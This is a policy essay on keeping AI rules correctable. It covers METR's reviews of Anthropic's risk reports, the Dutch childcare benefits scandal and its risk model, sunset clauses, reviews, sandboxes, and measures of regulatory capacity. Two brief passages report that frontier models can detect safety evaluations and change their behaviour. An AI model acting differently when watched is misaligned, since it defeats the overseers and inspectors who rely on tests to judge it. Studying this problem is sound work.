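The access was still worth having. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", without showing how close the company was to two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version.

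In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thinks it plausible that these models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. An auditor who only checked whether Anthropic had published a risk report on time would have missed both problems.

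The terms of access have varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. For the November assessment, METR had much wider access and the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and it took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. But access was still at Anthropic's discretion, and METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic can also refuse other evaluators, as it did in September when it declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute for testing, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

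A legal right of access would remove that dependence, but Rost points out that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour, so even an inspector with a model's full internal data may misjudge it. METR's team relied on records and interviews and didn't test the unreleased models.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions deserves some weight, because publishing the details would worsen the problem METR was studying if they taught competitors to move faster. Whether public officials should see them in confidence is a harder question. In a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused to give a House of Commons committee the full report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial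 sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material but does not rule out showing it to the committee confidentially, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

Illinois officials could be in the same position in 2028, with an audit report whose most useful pages are redacted. Their legislature could fix this more easily than the British committee can. The law already requires developers to keep each unredacted audit report for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so a short amendment could give the state the right to read it.

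## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Most AI rules in Europe and the United States are too new to show whether governments can correct them once they fail. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a completed case. By an early estimate, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud between 2005 and 2019. It ordered many of them to repay tens of thousands of euros. A self-learning risk model helped the authority choose whose claims to check. An ombudsman, an official and journalists gave warnings, but no one acted on them for years. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

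### A small shortfall and a full repayment

Parents receive the benefit as a monthly advance, based partly on their own estimates of income and childcare hours. The tax authority settles the final amount after the year ends, as Rijksoverheid's *Verbetertraject kinderopvangtoeslag* (2019) explains, so some repayments are unavoidable.

For years, parents who paid slightly less than their full childcare bill could lose the whole benefit. Advocatie's *Raad van State biedt excuses aan voor te strenge lijn in toeslagenaffaire* reports that the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, followed this "all or nothing" line from 2011 to October 2019. In an example from the government gazette, Staatscourant (2019), a childcare provider bills a parent €10,000. The parent receives €9,000 in advances and should add €1,000, but pays the provider only €9,500 in total. Under the strict line,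 the parent could lose the whole entitlement and owe €9,000. If the benefit instead covers 90% of what the parent paid, the entitlement is €8,550 and the debt is €450.

Political choices encouraged this severity. They had pushed the benefits office towards fighting fraud since 2011, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). The pressure grew after a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names.

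### What the risk model learned

The benefits office used its risk model for childcare and rent benefits from April 2013 to November 2019. The finance ministry described how it worked in a letter to parliament (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). Developers gave the model thousands of past claims that staff had judged correct or incorrect. The model looked for statistical links between those judgements and indicators such as income, number of children and distance to the childcare provider. Each month it gave new and changed claims a score from 0 to 1, and more than 90% scored below 0.2.

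Staff checked as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time for, without seeing the scores or the reasons for them. They made every decision themselves, but parents had to wait for the new payment during the check, sometimes for months.

One indicator was whether the claimant had Dutch nationality. Not having it raised the score, though never enough on its own to trigger a check. The office included this indicator because of the Bulgarian fraud and because staff had found more mistakes in claims from people without Dutch nationality. Another indicator, the age of a person's citizen service number, showed how long they had been in the country. Ministerie van Financiën (2022) later found that the people selected were disproportionately single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality. This is partly because the largest benefits go to people with low incomes.

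According to the ministry's letter, staff checked the claims that the model selected, and their verdicts became new training examples. This feedback loop could, in principle, have amplified bias. If the model sent more claims from foreign parents for checking, staff would have found more errors among them, and the next version could have treated foreign nationality as a stronger sign of risk.

Nobody has shown that this happened, and the evidence on nationality suggests the opposite. The model gave less weight to the nationality indicator as it received more examples of correct claims from people without Dutch nationality. Officials removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019. The office also added randomly chosen claims to the training data, which may have limited the bias.

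Errors in the verdicts are a more plausible problem. The ministry admits that the office sometimes wrongly cut a benefit because it had not properly recorded a parent's documents. If such cases were labelled as incorrect claims in the training data, the model partly learned to predict the office's mistakes. This is an inference too, and officials say they cannot reconstruct why the model selected particular people.

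In a simpler, well-documented loop, a check could lead staff to add a flag that sent all of a person's later claims and changes for manual review. In the benefits office's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), staff had flagged 233 of 600 sampled childcare claims that the model had selected, compared with 186 of 600 from another type of check. Being selected once therefore made later selection more likely, but staff asked for new evidence in only seven of the 233 cases.

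### How each ruling supported the next

The courts provide better evidence of self-reinforcing feedback. Under the law, a parent owes the amount to be recovered "in its entirety". In rulings such as one from November 2014, the Council of State held that this wording left officials no power to reduce the debt. It kept this strict interpretation as cases accumulated. In July 2018 it also ruled that recovering the benefit did not interfere with a parent's right to family life (discussed in Barkhuysen and Van Emmerik, 2019).

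Each strict ruling added to the precedents that a more lenient judge would have to reject. *Mens of computer* (Bolhuis, 2021) reports that most administrative judges saw little room for leniency even when they thought the result was disproportionate. A small minority, mainly in Rotterdam and The Hague, ruled more leniently.

Officials relied on the courts in turn. In 2019 they warned that the statute and the rulings left very little room to help one group of parents, and they advised against looking for that room because doing so would affect the foundations of the benefit system. The documents show that judges followed precedent and that officials cited it as a reason not to change course. One can only infer that lower judges conformed because they expected the Council to overturn them, or that ministers left the law alone because the courts kept upholding it. But the Council later said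 it had been in a "self-created legal trap", a phrase the MP Ceder (2021) quoted in parliament in *Motie van het lid Ceder*.

### Years of warnings

The table measures how long it took for each warning to lead to some correction, even a partial one.

| Warning | First response | Correction | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 August 2011: the office cancels a mother's benefit, and she contests the €34,566 debt | It rejects her objection in March 2017 | The Council of State rules for her on 23 October 2019 | 98 months |
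| 2013: the deputy ombudsman questions the nationality indicator | The office explains its rules and keeps the indicator | Officials remove it from the childcare model in October 2018 | About 5 years |
| 10 March 2017: an official writes that the office wrongly stopped 300 people's benefits and should compensate them | Managers do not act on the advice | The repair programme starts in 2020 | About 3 years |
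| April 2017: someone tells the data protection authority that the office records dual nationality | The tax authority wrongly denies it in July 2017 | It corrects its answer in April 2019, and the regulator reports violations in July 2020 | 24 months, then 39 |
| 9 August 2017: the national ombudsman criticises the harsh treatment of 232 families | The strict case law continues | The Council of State cites the ombudsman when it changes course on 23 October 2019 | 26 months |
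| September 2018: the affair reaches national attention through the press | The government appoints an advisory committee in 2019 | The committee recommends compensation on 14 November 2019 | 14 months |

Several people had noticed by 2017 that something was wrong, so the main failure was the failure to act. Officials made some of the corrections for reasons unrelated to the warnings. They dropped the nationality indicator because it no longer predicted errors, not because of the deputy ombudsman's doubts. They stopped using the model in November 2019 because they needed its staff to deal with a backlog of objections and complaints. They shut it down permanently only in July 2020, because it did not meet data protection law.

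Obstruction explains some of the delay. Aleid Wolfsen, the regulator's chair, says in Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* that the tax authority misled the investigators several times. Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie op verzoek om inlichtingen inzake onderzoek Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens naar Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2019) records that the regulator also had to demand answers by 20 September 2019, after the benefits office was slow to reply to questions sent in July. An organisation can withhold information for ordinary reasons, such as avoiding blame, so this obstruction is not evidence of path dependence.

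### The turning point of October 2019

On 23 October 2019 the Council of State abandoned the strict line in two rulings. In the case of the mother who owed €34,566, it held that the law obliges a parent to pay but does not oblige the office to demand the whole amount. Officials now had to weigh the consequences for the family and could reduce the debt. This was conversion in Mahoney and Thelen's terms, since the court reinterpreted wording that Parliament had not changed. In their commentary, Drahmann and Jongkind (2020) welcome the result but find the new reading surprising, because they consider full repayment the most logical interpretation of the text.

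The judges explained that they had learned from the many cases before them how serious the financial consequences were, and saw no sign of improvement. They also cited the ombudsman and a government advisory council that had studied problem debt. These outsiders gave the court the kind of external view that Sydow and colleagues consider necessary for leaving a path.

But new information doesn't fully explain the timing, because the ombudsman's findings were already two years old and the advisory council had published its debt study in June 2016. The judges heard the mother's case in November 2018 and took more than eleven months to decide it, while the affair was becoming a national scandal. Public pressure may have made the change easier, though the ruling doesn't mention it.

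The rulings restored choice by letting officials use a better rule that the courts had previously told them was unavailable. A decree in December applied the proportional calculation from 23 October onwards. The power to reduce debts was less generous at first. On 4 December 2019 the Council rejected another parent's appeal because her circumstances were not special enough. The October ruling also left the office to decide what to do about its older decisions, so families who already had debts needed a separate remedy.

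### Has the repair become rigid?

The government pays each recognised victim at least €30,000, and parents with larger losses can claim more. By 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 parents. NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reports that the budget was approaching €12 billion in October 2026, with thousands of objections still open. That is nearly €300,000 per recognised parent, though the money also pays for debt relief, help for children and administration. Sandra Palmen, the state secretary in charge, wrote the March 2017 memo.

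By mid-2026 officials had completed nearly all the full assessments of whether parents were victims, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). Most of the remaining work concerns additional damages. Parents can choose between a government website, MijnHerstel, and a foundation called SGH, which listens to their story and uses it to work out the damage. The website can produce an offer in a month and SGH takes about three times as long, yet four in five parents choose SGH (Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026)). They may also have to wait before SGH starts, and the MP Moinat (2026) put that wait at 180 days in *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*.

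SGH settles about 300 claims a month and would need to settle at least 675 to meet the government's end-of-2027 target. That rate implies roughly 10,000 claims over the 15 months from October 2026. At 300 a month, settling them would take until mid-2029, even if nobody else applied. The government already expects to miss its target, and Palmen estimates that a year's delay would cost about €200 million (Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026)).

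Delays in the repair may cause further delays. Parents are claiming penalty payments when officials miss legal deadlines, and handling these claims could take staff away from settling the original ones. Nobody has measured this effect, and a staff shortage alone would explain the backlog. The government has kept changing the scheme. It opened the faster online route last winter, and in October 2026 it proposed clearer steps and deadlines for parents and municipalities (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*).

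The repair is therefore slow but does not look locked in. It is slow partly because many parents would rather tell their story to a foundation than fill in another government form. The work may still grow, because on 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent, according to parliamentary questions by Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

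### Registers, supervisors and another scandal

The government also changed how it supervises algorithms. It developed a human rights impact assessment for them, decided to create an inspectorate for tax, benefits and customs, and launched a national algorithm register in 2022. The data protection authority began coordinating algorithm supervision in 2023. A register lets outsiders see that a system exists and ask about it, but it doesn't make anyone act on the answers. The deputy ombudsman knew about the nationality indicator in 2013, nine years before the register launched.

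The benefits office changed the feedback more directly. When it began developing another selection method in 2020, it chose not to reuse the old examples of correct and incorrect claims. The new method used fixed warning signs, such as a rent that changes three times in quick succession. Staff knew why they were checking a claim and told the claimant the reason. The office tried the method on 500 rent claims in 2021, and by December 2024 it was running a second pilot of a new model for rent benefit.

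Other agencies were slower to learn from the scandal. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool* (2025) examines a simple rule-based system that helped choose which students to check for wrongly awarded grants. The system contributed to indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background. The education agency used it until 2023, three years after the regulator condemned the nationality indicator. The government later apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

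### Harsh law or a biased algorithm?

The algorithm can reasonably be treated as secondary. The strict approach began two years before the model, and the mother who owed €34,566 had already lost her benefit in 2011. The model selected more than 80,000 people for checks on either benefit, but by January 2024 only about 5,500 of them had been recognised as victims, well under a fifth of all victims. A study by the benefits office found that staff treated claims selected by the model no more harshly than claims from other checks.

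The study is less reassuring than it sounds, because the other checks took place under the same harsh rules. The office's own staff collected the data, although two outside professors reviewed the design and results. They did not ask whether the decisions in individual cases were right.

The sample also left out the label "intent or gross negligence", which could prevent a parent from getting a personal payment plan. In earlier data, staff gave this label in about 12% of the childcare cases that the model selected, compared with under 1% of the rent cases. The size of the debts may explain the difference, because for some periods any debt above a certain amount led directly to the label.

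Harsh law explains most of the financial damage. Without the model, the office would have selected claims in some other way, and the strict rule would still have ruined families. If the courts had accepted proportional repayment from the start, the parent in the gazette's example would have owed €450 instead of €9,000, however the office selected the claim.

The discrimination was a separate wrong. A fairer repayment rule would not have stopped the office from checking people more often because they lacked Dutch nationality, and removing the nationality indicator in 2018 did not help parents who already had debts.

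## Expiry dates, mandatory reviews and other ways to keep rules open to change

The Dutch courts applied their all-or-nothing approach for eight years, and no deadline required them to reconsider it sooner. Legislators can write such deadlines into a law from the start. They can also let an agency update the details, or allow time-limited experiments under different rules.

Advocates of "adaptive governance", an idea that began in environmental management, recommend combinations of these devices for AI. In *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, Reuel and Undheim (2024) object to the practice of leaving laws unchanged for five or ten years. They propose permanent committees inside government with outside experts as guests, revision dates fixed in advance, and a shorter procedure for turning the committees' advice into binding requirements.

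### Expiry clauses

An expiry clause, or sunset clause, ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The law's supporters therefore need a majority to keep it, whereas normally its opponents would need a majority to repeal it.

An expiry date makes a law less rigid, but it doesn't remove the trained inspectors, contracts and software already in place. It weakens the feedback that locks the law in only by changing what people expect. Suppose a bank can spend €600,000 on compliance software that saves it €200,000 a year. The software takes three years to pay for itself, so a bank that expects the law to lapse in two will do the work by hand. It will then have less to lose if the law lapses, but it may also comply less well in the meantime.

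The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) set up a state AI office and was due to expire on 1 May 2025. *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025) moved the expiry date to 1 July 2027 and changed nothing else in the act. This looks like routine renewal, although the office was less than a year old and legislators had little to judge it by. They revised the office's duties a year later, in the *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), when no expiry was imminent.

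The clause covers only the chapter on the office, its research programme and its experiments, according to the state's *Repeal dates* (2025). The duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI are now in a separate chapter, *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which has no expiry date. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* does not make this distinction, describing the AI act as including a disclosure duty and treating the extension as keeping the act's provisions in force until 2027. If legislators do nothing, the office that studies whether the duties on companies work will close, but the duties will continue.

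China's main rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023 as "interim" measures, but they have no expiry date. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, expected a general AI law to replace them. The government then left that law out of its 2025 legislative plan, and regulators instead added separate rules on labelling AI-generated content. Interim rules can last for decades in China, where the government issued interim regulations on value-added tax in 1993 and a statute replaced them only in January 2026.

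Between 1976 and 1981, 36 American states passed sunset laws, which closed agencies on set dates unless legislators renewed them. Richard Kearney surveyed the results for *Public Administration Review* in 1990 and found that about a third of these states had since repealed or suspended their laws. Reviews took a great deal of legislators' time and led to few closures.

Texas kept its system, which reviews about 130 agencies, usually every twelve years. By the state's own count, legislators have abolished about 40 agencies outright and about 50 more while moving some of their work elsewhere. A permanent staff studies each agency and recommends changes before the vote, so legislators have a worked-out alternative to consider. However, there is no comparison group, and Texas might have closed some of these agencies anyway.

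The effect of an expiry date depends heavily on what legislators know when it arrives, as the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 shows. Sixteen of its surveillance powers were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and renewed the other two several times. Officials were using one of those two, Section 215, to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk, but most people who debated the renewals did not know this. The public learned of it from Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, and when Section 215 next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection.

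### Mandatory reviews

A review clause requires someone to examine a rule by a certain date, while the rule stays in force. The review is meant to provide the outside view that Sydow and colleagues think people need before they can leave a path. It also addresses Pierson's complaint that people in politics are bad at learning from their mistakes.

*Article 112* of the EU's AI Act, as enacted, requires the European Commission to assess every year whether to amend the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must also report on wider questions, such as whether the list of high-risk uses needs new headings. The Commission produced its first annual report in 2026, before the high-risk duties applied to anyone.

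The wider review has a similar problem. After the Digital Omnibus, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems start only eight months before the review's 2028 date, and those for AI in regulated products start on that date. The reviewers will be able to say very little about whether the duties protect people, although they will have plenty to report on how companies prepared.

Kolt and colleagues also note that the Act provides for changes to the high-risk list without specifying what information should lead to one. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, notes that the Act does contain criteria for updating its lists. These help the Commission decide once it has chosen to review a list, but no number of complaints or injuries obliges it to propose a change. Kolt and colleagues don't think this is necessarily a defect, because a rule that tries to foresee every contingency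 will also fail, in a different way. Still, an open-ended duty to review is easy to meet with a report that recommends nothing.

The best numbers on reviews come from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. In 2007 it examined nine agencies that had completed more than 1,300 reviews of existing regulations between 2001 and 2006. Reviews required by statute usually led to no change, while those that agencies started themselves led to changes more often. In 2014 it looked at 22 agencies that had chosen rules to review under an order from President Obama. More than 90% of their 246 completed reviews led to a revision, clarification or deletion.

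An agency that can choose which rules to review will tend to pick ones it already wants to change, and a statute may order reviews of many rules that need no change, so the figures don't establish that only voluntary reviews work. They suggest, however, that legally requiring an agency to review its rules does little to make it willing to act. The Dutch ombudsman's 2017 findings met the same unwillingness to act.

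### Powers to update the details

Passing a new statute to change one number is slow, so legislatures often let a government body change technical details. Under the AI Act, for example, the Commission can add uses to the high-risk list and change the computing threshold by delegated act. The FDA applies a similar idea to individual products when it accepts change control plans for medical AI.

Delegated updating is mainly a defence against policy drift. It makes it easier to change a detail after companies and other governments have adopted it. Suppose a list of risky uses leaves out software that sets rents. If the Act already had a suitable heading, the Commission could add the software in months instead of waiting years for a new law. But new headings and new bans still require legislation, as the ban on nudification apps did.

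These powers also do not let the Commission change the existing template. Any use it adds to the high-risk list carries the same duties as every other use on the list. The Commission cannot choose to regulate rent-setting software through strict liability or licensing instead. Keeping the list up to date may even make the template last longer, because it removes the embarrassing gaps that might have persuaded legislators to reconsider it. The Digital Omnibus extends the method to machinery, where the Commission can impose AI-specific safety requirements by delegated act, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

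Industry may capture the body that updates the rules. Reuel and Undheim acknowledge this risk, along with weak oversight, shallow analysis and uncertainty for companies. They also note that much of the expertise on generative AI sits in companies with their own interests. A committee that meets every few months to revise technical requirements will need that expertise, and few outsiders will have time to follow its work. Reuel and Undheim suggest reviews by third-party boards, set periods for deeper analysis and public consultation, and public funding for independent experts. The funding matters most for preventing capture, because a board without its own experts has to rely on what the companies tell it.

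Powers to update rules can also fail because nobody uses them. The Commission's power to update parts of the AI Act lasts five years from August 2024, then renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects. Unlike an ordinary expiry clause, this keeps the power in place by default. That suits a power that companies and regulators rely on, but the EU could keep it indefinitely without ever discussing whether the Commission was using it well.

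### Experiments with an end date

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a product under supervision and special terms for a limited time. In principle it can counter learning effects, because officials gain experience with a different rule before anyone has to adopt it for the whole market.

Sandboxes differ in whether they test the rule or only the product. Under the AI Act, a company in a sandbox gets advice on how to comply and can use the authority's report in its ordinary conformity assessment. National authorities must also report what they learn, but the companies mostly practise complying with the existing rules.

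Utah's office can suspend a rule for one company if the state agency responsible for the rule agrees. The first term can last no more than 12 months, and the office may grant two one-year extensions, so an experiment can run for three years at most. The office has to audit participants and can end an agreement at any time for any reason. Every November it reports its findings to a legislative committee and recommends legislation.

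Its best-known agreement lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after the state signed it. According to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026), the board strongly recommended suspending the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that such waivers are limited in time so that the state can collect data and report to legislators.

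The office has since tightened the terms, as its *Frequently Asked Questions* page explains. At first, doctors check every renewal before it reaches a pharmacist. The AI could originally move to lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total, but now it needs 250 within each group of medicines. The office also removed two drugs from the list, and the medical board set up a working group that meets the office regularly. This is a fairly good example of corrective capacity, since outsiders objected and officials changed the experiment within months.

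It is less clear what the experiment will teach legislators about the rule. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026) reports that after five months clinicians had agreed with most of the AI's recommendations. But they were reviewing answers the system had already given, which may have influenced them. Agreement also doesn't show whether patients did better or worse than they would have under the ordinary rule. To find out, the state would have to follow patients in the pilot and patients under the ordinary rule.

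Utah has turned some of the office's work into law. The office reported to legislators in its *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* that it had surveyed licensed professionals and was drafting legislation. With the office's support, Utah passed a law on mental-health chatbots in 2025. That law seems to have drawn more on surveys and discussions than on results from a completed trial. The office lists five recent laws that it supported, none of which deals with prescribing.

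Evidence from finance has a similar gap. In a 2020 paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Cornelli and colleagues found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the British financial regulator's sandbox. The extra capital helps the firms, but it doesn't show whether the regulator wrote better rules afterwards.

An experiment can also last so long that it becomes hard to end. Senator Ted Cruz's proposed SANDBOX Act would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years, according to Hooper Lundy. By then a company would have trained its staff and designed its products around the waiver, and would probably argue that ending it was too disruptive. A three-year federal freeze on state AI laws could create the same problem.

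### The case for rules that are hard to change

Every device described so far makes a rule less certain, and companies will not build a testing laboratory or train auditors for a rule that may not last. American wind power shows the effect of such doubt. A federal tax credit for wind farms was due to lapse at the end of 2012, so developers rushed to finish projects and installed about 13 gigawatts that year. They installed only about one gigawatt in 2013, although Congress had renewed the credit in the first days of January. Installations fell partly because developers had brought work forward, and a subsidy affects investment more directly than a safety rule does. But a regulator that relies on an auditing industry should expect something similar if the duty to hire auditors keeps coming close to expiry.

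Schiff notes that technology companies have repeatedly asked for clear and consistent definitions, while industry groups have warned against legislating too early. Both positions suit companies that want to avoid new duties, but the first is also reasonable, because a small firm can plan around a strict rule more easily than around one that changes every year.

Citizens rely on rules too. If a right expires while legislators argue over renewing it, a person whom a hiring system rejects a month later cannot use it. Rights against discrimination are not a case of lock-in, because legislators deliberately make them hard to repeal to protect people who are often unpopular or few.

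Flexible rules are also easy for a hostile government to remove. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI gave agencies wide discretion and needed no vote in Congress, which made it quick to issue and adapt. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California and New York later wrote its computing threshold into statutes, which no governor can revoke alone. Whether the revocation was a loss depends on one's view of the order. Rules that no election can change also have drawbacks, since voters had just elected a president who promised to revoke this one.

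### How a future government could use a reform

*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) proposes judging reforms by the openings they leave for the next government. The paper models governments' use of AI to make administrative decisions, not rules for AI companies. A ministry can use AI lawfully only if courts and auditors can check the results, so it writes fixed criteria for which decisions pass and which need further review. A later government that wants to misuse the ministry inherits those criteria, and its officials can revise and resubmit a proposal until it passes while keeping the appearance of legality.

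In Peterson's main version of the model, the chance that such a government succeeds by these means is:

chance = 1 − e^−(baseline + exploitability × scale × standardisation)

Scale is the share of official decisions that go through the system. Standardisation measures how fixed and reusable the criteria are. Stronger safeguards lower exploitability, and the baseline covers abuse that doesn't need the system. With an illustrative baseline of 0.1 and exploitability of 2, the chance of abuse is 16% if scale and standardisation are both 0.2, and rises to 75% if both are 0.8.

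Standardisation also makes open lawbreaking easier to detect, because it produces clear records. Peterson assumes that this benefit shrinks as procedures become more thorough, while standardisation keeps helping a patient insider. Past some point, further standardisation can therefore increase the total risk. In the model, records that outsiders can check always reduce risk, while approval criteria that insiders can learn and reuse always increase it, though reformers usually introduce the two together.

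The most important result for path dependence is that a later government may only partly reverse changes made in a crisis. Suppose a budget crisis pushes a government to the 75% position, and a well-meaning successor wants to get below 50%. It cannot easily shrink a system that delivers daily services, so it tries to make the criteria less standardised. At a scale of 0.8, it would have to cut standardisation from 0.8 to about 0.37. If each step is harder than the last, it may stop at 0.5, which leaves the chance at 59%. Peterson predicts such partial rollbacks after crises, especially where the installed system is large.

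The paper has no data, so this is a prediction that researchers could test. It also depends on grey areas in the law surviving standardisation. Peterson concedes in an appendix that the danger from further standardisation can disappear if clearer rules remove those areas fast enough. Outside the model, Peterson argues that human officials can be harder to misuse than software because some refuse, leak or complain. Some Dutch officials warned their superiors about the childcare benefits, but managers still took years to act. Human resistance may be a weaker safeguard than Peterson suggests.

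Peterson recommends limiting how many versions a political leader can submit, separating the people who review decisions from those who carry them out, and having courts or other bodies that can quickly reverse an abuse. These safeguards preserve records for outsiders while making the process harder for insiders to learn.

### Changing the feedback or scheduling a debate

Peterson's question also applies to ways of keeping AI rules open to change, though the paper does not extend it to them. The table includes both this question and the one about feedback.

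| Device | If nobody acts | Effect on the feedback | Opening for a hostile government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry clause | The rule ends | People invest less in the rule, if they believe the date | It can end a protection by blocking renewal |
| Mandatory review | The rule stays | None directly | Small, though it can appoint friendly reviewers |
| Delegated updating | The details stay | Details are cheaper to change, but the template may last longer | It can weaken details without a new law |
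| Sandbox that suspends a rule | The old rule returns | Officials and companies gain experience of an alternative | It can grant waivers to its allies |
| Sandbox that teaches compliance | The rule stays | Strengthens the existing rule | Small |

Mandatory reviews only schedule a debate. Expiry clauses mostly do the same, but with higher stakes because the rule lapses if it isn't renewed. The debate tends to end in renewal unless somebody has prepared an alternative. Delegated updating does change the rules, but only within the approach that legislators have already chosen.

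A sandbox that suspends a rule comes closest to changing the feedback that favours the common choice, because it can train people in an alternative and produce a record of its results. But a waiver for one company has little effect by itself. The common choice's advantage shrinks only if the regulator then accepts the tested method from anyone who can meet its conditions. A legislature could make that more likely by paying for a proper comparison of the old and new rules and setting the expiry date for shortly after the results are due.

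Some duties should be harder to remove than to add. The AI Act partly works this way, since the Commission may take a use off the high-risk list only if it no longer poses significant risks and removing it does not lower the overall level of protection. Legislators could also set expiry dates for technical methods while keeping the underlying right permanent. A company would then have to show every few years that its way of testing for discrimination still worked, while the ban on discrimination would stay in force without a new vote.

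## Indicators of a regulatory system losing its capacity to correct itself

Investigators could not work out how long the Dutch authorities had ignored each warning about childcare benefits until the scandal had broken. Governments could collect similar dates and counts for AI rules while the rules are still in use, because noticing a failing rule, deciding on a change and carrying it out all leave records that they can count.

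Trends in these measures are more informative than single readings. An agency with 40 engineers may be well or badly staffed, but one that loses half its engineers while its duties double is clearly in trouble. A bad trend could come from lock-in, budget cuts or lobbying, and these measures don't show which.

### Noticing: who supplies the evidence

One measure of a regulator's independence is the share of its formal findings that rest entirely on documents written by the companies it regulates. If this share keeps rising, the agency is increasingly limited to what those companies show it. Researchers could calculate the share from published decisions, or an audit office could calculate it from the case files.

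For general-purpose models, the EU AI Act separates evidence that developers supply from evidence that the regulator gathers itself. Article 91 lets the AI Office demand documents from developers, and Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The Office can use the second power if the documents are insufficient or if its panel of scientists warns of a systemic risk. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Enforcement has therefore begun with evidence from companies, in line with the Act's design. The number of its own evaluations that the Office has completed by the end of 2027 will be a useful indicator.

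The Office also has sources outside the companies' official channels. Fortune (2026) describes a tool that lets technology workers report illegal conduct confidentially. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reports that the scientific panel has 60 independent members.

Britain's AI Security Institute can produce independent evidence by running its own tests. For example, it recently found that two leading open models were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. But Rost points out that companies decide whether to give the institute early access to their models, and that nobody has to tell Parliament when they refuse.

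A high share of company evidence can be a misleading sign, because the best evidence is often inside the company, as METR found at Anthropic. A regulator could lower the share by asking companies fewer questions. Outside tests can also be wrong. Rost cites research in which frontier models recognised safety evaluations with nearly 80% accuracy. A better measure would look only at the company claims that decided a case and count the share that someone outside the company had checked.

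### Noticing: technical staff

Checking those claims takes people who understand the technology. Euronews (2024) reported in May that the EU's AI Office would have 140 staff, about 80 of whom the Commission still had to recruit. Two years later it had just over 140. More than 40 worked in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to a Commission reply to Parliament cited in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a slightly lower figure for the unit that evaluates models.

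Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety and compliance units have 71 people in total and that about 40 more posts are expected in 2027. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The planned hiring would bring the two units to only about 111 people, some of whom will work on other parts of the Act.

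The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year. That is about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), so the British figure would be roughly $80 million. NIST, the standards institute that houses the American centre, puts the centre's budget at $11 million and planned to raise it to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks the centre probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

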